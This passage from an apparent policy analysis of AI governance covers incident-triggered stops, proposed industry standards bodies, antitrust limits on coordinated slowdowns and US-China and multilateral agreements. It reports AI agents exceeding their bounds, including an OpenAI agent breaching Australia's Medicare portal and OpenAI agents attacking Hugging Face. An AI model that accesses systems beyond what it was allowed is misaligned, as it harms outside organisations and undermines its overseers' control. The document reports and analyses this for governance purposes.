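If a stop costs $20 million a day and a real danger would do $200 million of damage a day, the members should stop once they think the danger is more than 9% likely. If the likely damage is only $100,000 a day, as it might be for a breach like the one at Medicare, they should stop only if they are more than 99.5% sure of the danger. A smaller measure, such as suspending a single test, can still make sense in that case, because it might cost only $10,000 a day, which lowers the threshold to 9%.

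The Medicare case also shows how common false alarms could be. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the Australian government first suspected the agent of interfering with three other official websites, where its activity turned out to be normal. A rule that stopped all agents on any suspicion would have been wrong three times out of four. Fladgate, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents went beyond acceptable bounds. If a joint body received 20,000 such reports a year, it would have to read about 55 a day, and its staff would probably start to ignore them.

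Members could handle this by grading incidents before reporting them, as OpenAI plans to do internally with severity-based escalation triggers. They might report a test agent that opens a forbidden file only in a monthly summary, but would have to send a notice within 24 hours if an agent entered another organisation's systems. The grade would have to depend on what the agent did rather than how much harm it caused, because developers often learn about the harm last. When OpenAI's staff noticed its agents on the open internet in May, the company knew of no harm to anyone outside it.

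## Joint bodies proposed for AI companies

AI companies do not yet have a joint body that could collect incident reports from all of them or order a temporary stop. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a joint body that would test frontier models before release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned a body of their own, without the government backing he asked for.

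### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the United States set up a standards body that the federal government would oversee and industry would mostly pay for. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would need a large budget to hire leading researchers and buy computing power for its tests.

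The testing would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each. Any model that meets the thresholds is "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether it is open or closed. All other models are exempt.
2. The developer voluntarily shares such a model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model's abilities in hacking, biology and other dangerous fields, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security is involved. It may also check whether AI agents deceive people or try to get around their safeguards.
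4. After release, the developer and the body deal with any critical flaws that come to light.

Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret from developers, who could otherwise train their models to pass them. It would update the tests perhaps every three months.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide that the tests were good enough. He also suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if necessary, but doesn't say what would trigger it, who would vote on it or how long it would last.

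His review is also tied to release, so it would miss much of what happens inside a company. He published the proposal one day after OpenAI's agents ended their attack on Hugging Face, before the public knew about the attack. Roughly 95% of those agents ran an internal research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. A body that reviews models in the last 30 days before release would probably not have examined that model.

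The proposal quickly won support. Fortune (2026) counted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block among its supporters. Hassabis claimed that the leaders of the other major developers agreed at a high level, and he wanted the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He stopped running Google's AI efforts in August. He is now DeepMind's chair, plans to spend more time on policy and still calls for international standards, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

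### Where FINRA gets its power

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American brokers. It is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a body that an industry funds and partly runs to set and enforce rules for its own members. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA also licenses brokers, monitors the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, and its members' fees pay for the work.

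Its power rests on federal securities law:

- Almost every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to ordinary brokers. A firm that FINRA expels has to leave the business.
- FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members, fine or suspend them, and bar individuals from the industry. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation.
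- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can change the rules itself.

FINRA can enforce its fines mainly because membership is compulsory. Members pay because they can't stay in business otherwise, but a firm that has already left can refuse. FINRA's predecessor expelled a brokerage called Fiero Brothers and fined it $1 million, and FINRA later went to court to collect the money. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA had no authority to sue for its fines.

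Government supervision also matters when a private body can exclude companies from an industry. In 2024 a different appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought a private body probably could not have the final say on whether a company may stay in its industry. If Congress let a private AI body keep models off the market, Congress would probably also have to let a government agency review each decision to block a model.

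### The model without the law

In its first stage, the body Hassabis proposed would have none of these legal powers. A developer could decline or fail the review and still release the model.

Suppose a review delays a release by 30 days and each day costs the developer $10 million. If the review is voluntary, the developer will submit its model only if a pass is worth more than $300 million, for example because customers trust the result. If a pass is a legal condition for American sales worth $20 billion a year, the developer will submit its model even if customers don't care about the result. The voluntary review would cost less, and attract more developers, if it ran alongside tests the company had to do anyway.

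Hassabis expects "Frontier Lab" status to carry prestige. That prestige may attract newcomers, but OpenAI doesn't need a standards body to tell customers that it is at the frontier. Without the law, the body could still offer common tests and skilled testers. INPO, the nuclear operators' association, also relied on its members' cooperation, but it had the backing of a regulator that could close their plants.

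The government could add some pressure without a new statute by buying only models that had passed testing. Cloud companies already need a FedRAMP security authorisation for most of the services they sell to federal agencies. A similar rule would influence developers that want government contracts, though it would not stop them from selling untested models to other customers.

The White House considered a body with official backing. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Bloomberg reported three days after Hassabis published his essay that officials were reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing. The plan later stalled.

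### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with rivals to create a joint body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A spokesperson also confirmed talks with Google and Anthropic about a coordinated safety framework, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

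Nearly everything else publicly known about the body comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information in September. They gave its tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and said the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cautioned that The Next Web had not verified this account.

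The fullest retelling, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four planned functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before deployment;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- working out how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- certifying independent auditors.

These functions are sensible choices, because developers' published promises are often too vague for an auditor to check, and OpenAI reported the Medicare breach 29 days after discovering it. But none of the four functions limits the pace of development, and Stan notes that the reports do not describe SAFA's enforcement powers.

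#### Candidates

The companies were looking for a chief executive, a chair and scientific advisers. The people under discussion included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 reports only that they had not formally contacted some of the people on the list.

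Two possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's testing centre. Both know the field well but would have conflicts of interest. METR has evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so Barnes should have no part in certifying METR.

#### Testing and membership

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre in the Department of Commerce, already tests some frontier models. Some people in SAFA's working group doubted that CAISI had enough resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add further tests. In September the group had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself or how it and CAISI would divide the work.

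If SAFA had its own testers, they could apply one standard to every member and build experience across companies, but the companies they tested would be paying them. If SAFA only certified auditors, each developer could choose the most lenient one on the list. CAISI does not depend on the companies for money, though it depends on Congress and the administration.

Membership was also unsettled. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, but SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models reached a threshold that SAFA would set. SAFA would seem to have no way to hold a company to its standards unless the company joined or a law required it to comply.

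As of early December, the three companies do not appear to have announced SAFA's launch or named its chief executive. SAFA's founders are due to hire external auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord, so they will probably choose their first auditors before SAFA can certify any. SAFA could still assess those auditors later, but it would then be judging its own founders' choices.

### The designs compared

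The leaders of the three companies favoured different kinds of oversight body in the summer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from its first day. Altman preferred an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The table covers the designs aimed at companies and includes FINRA for comparison.

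| | FINRA | Hassabis's body at first | Hassabis's body later | SAFA, as reported | Amodei's agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nearly all brokers, by law | Frontier developers that choose to take part | Every developer deploying a frontier model in the US | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; others undecided | None; the law would cover developers |
| Votes | Members elect part of a board on which public members outnumber industry ones | Board with independent experts; voting rules open | The same | No rules announced | Officials decide |
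| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Mostly industry | Not announced | Up to Congress |
| Access to information | Can demand records and testimony | Models that developers choose to share | Models awaiting release | Direct access to models undecided | Up to Congress |
| Power to delay a model | – | None | Can keep a failed model off the US market | None reported | Can block a release |
| Consequence of refusing | Fines or expulsion from the industry | Perhaps some loss of prestige | No US release | None reported | Release would be illegal |

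The bodies that could open soonest are also the easiest for a developer to ignore. That may be acceptable for the first year or two, since a compulsory test does little good if nobody yet knows how to write one. Hassabis proposes voluntary testing first and compulsory testing later, which follows the same logic. The risk is that testing never becomes compulsory, because the developers that benefit from a voluntary system will help judge whether it is ready to become law.

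Voting rules also matter in a small body. If SAFA's three founders all had to agree, any one of them could veto a strict standard. If two votes were enough, two companies could slow down the third, which might then sue them under competition law.

### When an agreement to slow down breaks the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court considering a joint slowdown by AI developers would decide whether it restrains trade unreasonably.

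A court would first ask whether there was an agreement. A company that slows down on its own doesn't break section 1, so OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's delayed training run raise no problem if each company decided independently. If several companies slowed down after private talks, the court could infer an agreement even without a signed document.

Public offers carry some legal risk too. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to describe the terms on which Valassis would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC acted under a separate law on unfair competition, which did not require it to show that the rival had accepted. An AI developer that publicly promises to slow down if others do the same makes a similar offer, though about safety rather than price.

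The court would then ask what the agreement restricts. If rivals have agreed to fix prices or limit output, the court condemns the agreement without hearing their reasons. It judges most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can reply that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefits. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output or innovation, which makes it one of the riskier kinds of agreement.

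#### The engineers' case

A safety motive may not justify an agreement that restricts competition, under *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one. The society argued that price competition would push engineers into cheap, dangerous designs. The Supreme Court held that a court may consider how an agreement affects competition, but not whether competition is good for the public. Congress has to make any exception for an industry where competition is too dangerous.

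Developers who argue for pacing often say that racing makes them careless, so they want to agree to race less. In court, this amounts to arguing that competition is the problem, and the engineers lost with the same argument.

Developers would do better to argue that their agreement helps competition. A shared safety test, for example, lets customers compare products they could not judge for themselves. This defence suits a rule that no member releases a model until it passes the test, but not an agreement to postpone all training for 60 days, because the benefit of postponing comes from reducing competition.

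The law leaves slightly more room for such agreements than this suggests. In 1993 a federal appeals court considered an agreement between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Ivy League universities not to compete for students with financial aid. It ordered the trial court to seriously consider the claim that the agreement made the universities more accessible to poorer students, but the case settled before a final ruling. No court has yet had to decide whether rivals may agree not to compete when they have strong evidence that continuing to compete could cause a catastrophe.

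The following table applies these principles to AI. No court has ruled on any of the four cases.

| What rivals agree to do | Likely position in US law |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about attacks and security flaws | Usually lawful |
| Use the same safety test | Usually lawful if they choose the test fairly |
| Release no model until it passes the test | Uncertain; depends on how objective and how strict the test is |
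| Postpone training or stay below a capability limit | High risk unless the government authorises it |

Competition law therefore favours consultation over commitments. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to define their cooperation narrowly, limit exchanges of sensitive information and keep making their own decisions. A company that promises to stop when its rivals stop has given up part of that independence. Even consultation can breach competition law if it covers future release dates.

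European law creates similar difficulties. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. The case shows that rivals can break the law by slowing technical progress, even if they never discuss prices. AI developers would say their situation is different because they would be delaying something dangerous rather than a technology that protects the public.

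### Legal ways to cooperate

Developers could reduce their antitrust exposure by working through a standards body. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a standards organisation that notifies the authorities is judged under the rule of reason and pays at most the actual damages, instead of the usual three times that amount. This protection covers the organisation but not the companies taking part in it. The organisation must also be open, balance different interests and allow appeals, so a body in which three rivals wrote the rules would have trouble qualifying.

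The act also protects joint research. A shared project to build better monitoring tools would fit well, but a promise by the companies to delay their own research would not.

Developers could also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department would currently challenge a plan. A favourable letter would reassure executives, but it would not stop a customer or a state from suing. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance.

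In a 2014 joint statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq notes that this statement doesn't necessarily settle questions about the pace of development, capabilities or release dates.

The president could go further under the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies on national-defence grounds. Participants have a defence against antitrust claims, and officials supervise their meetings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 for companies that made and distributed medical supplies during the pandemic. Trump is unlikely to use the act for a slowdown, which he has rejected.

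Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption. The legal analysis site Lawfare suggests safe harbours for safety work or a law modelled on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. Finally, Congress could impose a mandatory waiting period. Companies that obey it have not made an agreement with one another, and American law has long allowed rivals to lobby together for such a rule.

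### Whether developers need a waiver

In September Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and that he saw no need for a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

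The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Lehane is probably right that talks on jailbreaks, tests and incidents need no antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, also thinks that legitimate safety work needs none. But Amodei's essay also proposed common limits on the rate of progress, which are much harder to defend under existing law. Felstead concluded in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026) that antitrust law might prevent even a coordinated pause that the companies could verify.

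Felstead argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of an antitrust investigation may deter companies from joint testing and information sharing even when the work is clearly beneficial. The lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Both can be right, since a cautious legal department may advise against conduct that a court would allow.

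The requests seem to have grown since September. Companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Such an exemption would allow much more than certain conversations.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who warned of "moat digging", fears that regulation would keep new competitors out while an exemption would let existing ones stop competing. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that another senior American official was more open, saying enforcers need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

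### A cartel, a moat or a fig leaf

The harshest critics think a joint slowdown would simply be a cartel. Companies that spend billions of dollars to stay ahead of one another would all save money by agreeing to spend less, and customers would wait longer for better models. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse".

A cartel and a sincere safety agreement could contain the same promise to delay, so good intentions don't answer this objection. Their other terms can help distinguish the two. A safety agreement should specify the danger it addresses and end when developers have dealt with it. It should not cover prices, customers or total spending, and an outside body should be able to cancel it. Hanley and Rao do not reject all talks, since they also propose a way to structure them until political leaders act.

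#### Barriers to entry

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argues that the rules for such an important technology should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Both Gomez and the companies he criticises have a commercial interest in the matter.

Part of the concern is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $200 million. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would spare most small companies, but it would not help a company about to reach the threshold, which is when that company would start to threaten the leaders.

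A company can also use a standards body to damage a rival directly. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which writes safety codes for boilers, issued a letter suggesting that a new device from a small manufacturer, Hydrolevel, was unsafe. An employee of Hydrolevel's main competitor was vice-chair of the relevant committee and had helped arrange the letter. The competitor's sales staff then showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable.

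SAFA could guard against this by barring members' employees from decisions about rivals and letting every developer appeal to someone independent. It could also put open-source representatives on its board, as Hassabis proposes, and add smaller companies. These safeguards would slow its decisions somewhat, but they seem worth the delay for standards and certification, where a few weeks rarely matter.

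#### Meta and Nvidia

The White House's plan for a body with official backing stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Stan reports only that the plan lacked support within the administration. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved. If 李's account is accurate, Zuckerberg and Huang's opposition to government oversight helped bring about a body in which their rivals write the standards.

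Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should make its own products safe. That would be enough if an unsafe model harmed only the company's own customers, but the attack on Hugging Face harmed a company that had no part in OpenAI's test. Developers have too little reason to prevent damage to others. One option is to make them pay for it through the courts, but that works poorly for a disaster too large for any company to compensate.

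Nvidia also has a financial interest in the outcome, because it sells chips to the companies that would slow down. Nvidia and Meta both later signed the White House Accord, which commits them to meet other developers regularly to set standards. They may therefore object less to coordination than to a body with authority over them.

#### Self-policing

Other critics expect a body like SAFA to be too weak. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worries by setting up a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem.

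FINRA's record offers them some support. Bernard Madoff, who had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor, ran a fraud that collapsed in 2008, when his clients' accounts showed about $65 billion in invented balances. FINRA examined his brokerage but had no authority over the investment-advice business where he ran the fraud. The SEC had that authority but missed the fraud despite repeated warnings, so government supervision was not a complete remedy either.

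A body that reviewed only models awaiting release would similarly miss models that a developer uses only internally. SAFA's founders would have to extend incident reporting and audits to these models and give auditors year-round access to the company's systems. They could write both requirements into SAFA's membership rules without waiting for Congress.

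## Consultation and commitments between states

A body like SAFA would have no Chinese members, and American law can't make a Chinese developer join. If Chinese developers are to slow down together with American ones, the two governments will have to agree on it.

### What changes when the members are states

No court can make a state keep its promises against its will. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general authority of the International Court of Justice. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting rebels there. The United States vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and it never paid compensation. Most arms treaties also let a member leave with a few months' notice. In practice, a state that breaks an agreement faces only the penalties that other members are willing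 to impose.

A state may also gain more from a breach than a company would, because a government that falls behind may fear losing a war, whereas a developer loses customers. The state also has more to hide for the same reason, since an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also learn how to disable it.

Governments would sign an AI treaty, but companies would have to comply with it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. An AI treaty could copy that clause, but each state would still need laws to carry it out, and these can take years. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but the US Senate did not approve it until April 1997. Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, and international inspectors first visited private American chemical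 plants in May 2000. The law also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The Chinese government can probably give its companies orders more quickly, but foreigners would find it harder to learn whether the companies had obeyed.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union faced most of these problems in May 1972, when they signed two agreements on nuclear weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each side defend two sites (later one) against missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

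Neither side would admit inspectors, so each watched the other with satellites and other "national technical means". The ABM Treaty forbade them to interfere with these or to hide things from them deliberately. But a satellite picture of a new hole in the ground doesn't show whether the hole is for a missile or a control room. The two governments therefore created the Standing Consultative Commission, where each could ask the other what it was doing. The treaty gave it several tasks:

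- to consider questions about compliance and situations that looked ambiguous;
- to exchange information that either side volunteered to build confidence;
- to deal with unintended interference with satellites and other means of checking;
- to agree on how and when to dismantle weapons;
- to consider amendments and further limits on arms.

Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, in private, and could publish their proceedings only if both agreed. The commission had no inspectors or judges and could not impose penalties. The governments had committed to limits on weapons, and they used the commission for regular consultation about whether each side was keeping to them.

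In its first years it settled several disputes, which the US State Department described in a report to the Senate in 1978:

| Who raised it | The question | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| United States | New Soviet silos looked as if they might hold extra missiles | The Soviet side said they were for launch control, and later evidence convinced the Americans |
| Soviet Union | Shelters over American missile silos hid the work inside from satellites | The United States said they kept out the weather, but cut their size by almost half |
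| United States | The Soviet Union seemed to be testing an air-defence radar against missiles | The activity stopped soon after the Americans raised it |
| Soviet Union | It had itself fallen behind in dismantling old launchers | It admitted the delay and agreed to start no more sea trials of the submarines replacing them until it had caught up |

In each of these questions, the facts were ambiguous or the breach was small, and each side could correct the problem easily. Privacy probably helped too, because a government could change what it was doing without appearing to admit wrongdoing.

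#### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the summer of 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Under the ABM Treaty, any new early-warning radar had to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so that it could not help guide interceptors defending the interior. This one stood about 800 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia.

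The United States raised the matter in the commission that autumn. The Soviet side replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Americans didn't believe this, and the commission had no way to decide who was right. President Reagan publicly accused the Soviet Union of an almost certain violation in January 1984. The Soviet government in turn accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its own radars in Greenland and Britain. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, came to believe that both governments used the commission to hide Soviet violations.

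In 1987 the Soviet government let a group of American congressmen tour the unfinished radar station. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar openly violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union took it down over the following years.

Six years passed between the radar's detection and the Soviet admission. Verification had worked, since satellites found the radar before it was in use, and the commission had given the Americans somewhere to ask about it. But the commission could only clear up misunderstandings, and Soviet officials knew what the radar was for. They had apparently chosen the site because building further north, where the treaty would have allowed it, would have cost more. The dispute ended after the United States refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood, and after the Soviet Union gained a new leader,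 Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations.

The delay did little harm because a large radar takes years to build. If two states set up a similar commission for AI, a forbidden 90-day training run could start and finish between the commission's half-yearly sessions.

### The US-China channel and dialogue

The United States and China have agreed to consult each other on AI but have no agreed limits for that consultation to support. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September 2026, they agreed on a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House listed these as separate items. The White House gave no date for opening the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell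 the other.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the channel to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days earlier. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of that conversation. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Bessent wanted the two sides to agree first on the main dangers, and that he named uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers.

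#### Two accounts of one agreement

The American announcement calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says both leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term. China's own statement calls them the China-US AI Dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The governments also date the dialogue differently. Bessent presented it in November as a new dialogue that Trump had ordered. But in May, after a summit in Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had announced that the two leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence".

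More importantly, the two governments want different things from the talks. American officials talk mostly about incidents and non-state actors. Guo spoke of promoting the "development and governance of AI" together, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which carries a report from the state news agency Xinhua, placed the New York talks within consultations on economic and trade issues and called them candid, in-depth and constructive. China may therefore expect progress on AI safety to bring some progress on trade and technology, which Washington has so far tried to keep separate from AI safety.

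In May 2024, the Biden administration and China held a dialogue on AI in Geneva. China used it to protest against American restrictions, according to its own official summary, and no second round followed. In May 2026, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thought that leaving chip exports to other meetings might improve the atmosphere at AI talks, TAG24 reports.

#### What has happened since

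In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that the next round was due in Shenzhen, alongside a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. On the eve of that meeting, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December, the two governments did not appear to have published a threshold for alerts or any other protocol.

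Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about the threshold for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If an agent did to a Chinese agency what OpenAI's agent did to Australia's Medicare portal, only Triolo's threshold would require a warning to Beijing. His threshold would catch problems earlier, but it would produce many more alerts about harmless events, and a rival would learn something about American models from each one.

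Triolo also points out that a government can pass on only what it knows, so both countries first need rules that make their companies report serious incidents. China already requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, though not every AI agent failure is a cybersecurity incident. In the United States, the main duties to report AI incidents come from state laws. A developer could comply with California's SB 53 without the federal government learning of an incident in time to contact the Chinese government.

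Even a well-designed channel fails if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry declined and later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks. The governments could reduce this risk by letting technical staff send and acknowledge warnings without political approval.

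For now the channel lets the governments warn each other but doesn't oblige them to. Bessent said either side should be able to warn the other promptly. If the governments agreed on which events require a warning and how soon to send it, they would have a conditional commitment.

Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still considers the dialogue useful for building confidence, and it requires little of either side. But neither government has promised the other that it will limit anything.

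### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration, also known as the Paris call for AI safety and security. The Canadian prime minister's office published the list of signatories, which Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) reproduces:

- the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
- the companies Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia;
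- the non-profits LawZero, SaferAI and AI Safety Connect, and the French research institute Ifri.

Only two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed the White House Accord. Bessent and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting that produced the call, but none of their countries is on the list. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on assessing risks but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

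ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the French presidency's statement. Developers promise to inform the public about their systems' abilities, limitations and known risks, to help qualified outsiders evaluate them, and to strengthen internal oversight. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. Together the signatories promise a common framework for tests, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository.

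The repository may be the most useful of these promises, because anyone can see whether it exists and which companies' models are in it. The promise on liability is more important but much vaguer. It would matter in a case like the Medicare breach.

Accounts differ on whether developers promised to shut down dangerous systems. BetaKit reports that they will shut systems down when things go wrong. ABC Color, citing the French statement, reports that they will set up mechanisms to interrupt their systems. A company could keep the second promise by building a mechanism that it never uses. A promise to use the mechanism would be a conditional commitment, but the signatories would still have to define which failures trigger it.

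Libnanews notes that the French statement sets no timetable or sanctions. The statement also doesn't commit anyone to slow down. Its main achievement is putting states and developers under the same text, which neither the US-China dialogue nor the White House Accord does.

### Britain's proposed G20 compact

The G20, a forum of large economies, includes the United States and China, the two countries missing from Paris. Britain takes over its presidency in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

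10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

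These are goals rather than commitments. A more concrete document may come sooner, because Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which the institute told Burnham it had found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

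The timetable is slow given that warning. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about eightfold between Burnham's speech and the summit. Burnham conceded that the world couldn't wait until November 2027, and he wants international work to begin as soon as Britain's presidency starts.

G20 declarations have no legal force, and because the group normally decides by consensus, a single member can block or weaken them. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The American government's testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This offer may do more than the compact in the near term, because a government can accept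 it without anyone else's consent.

The next table sorts the parts of the three arrangements.

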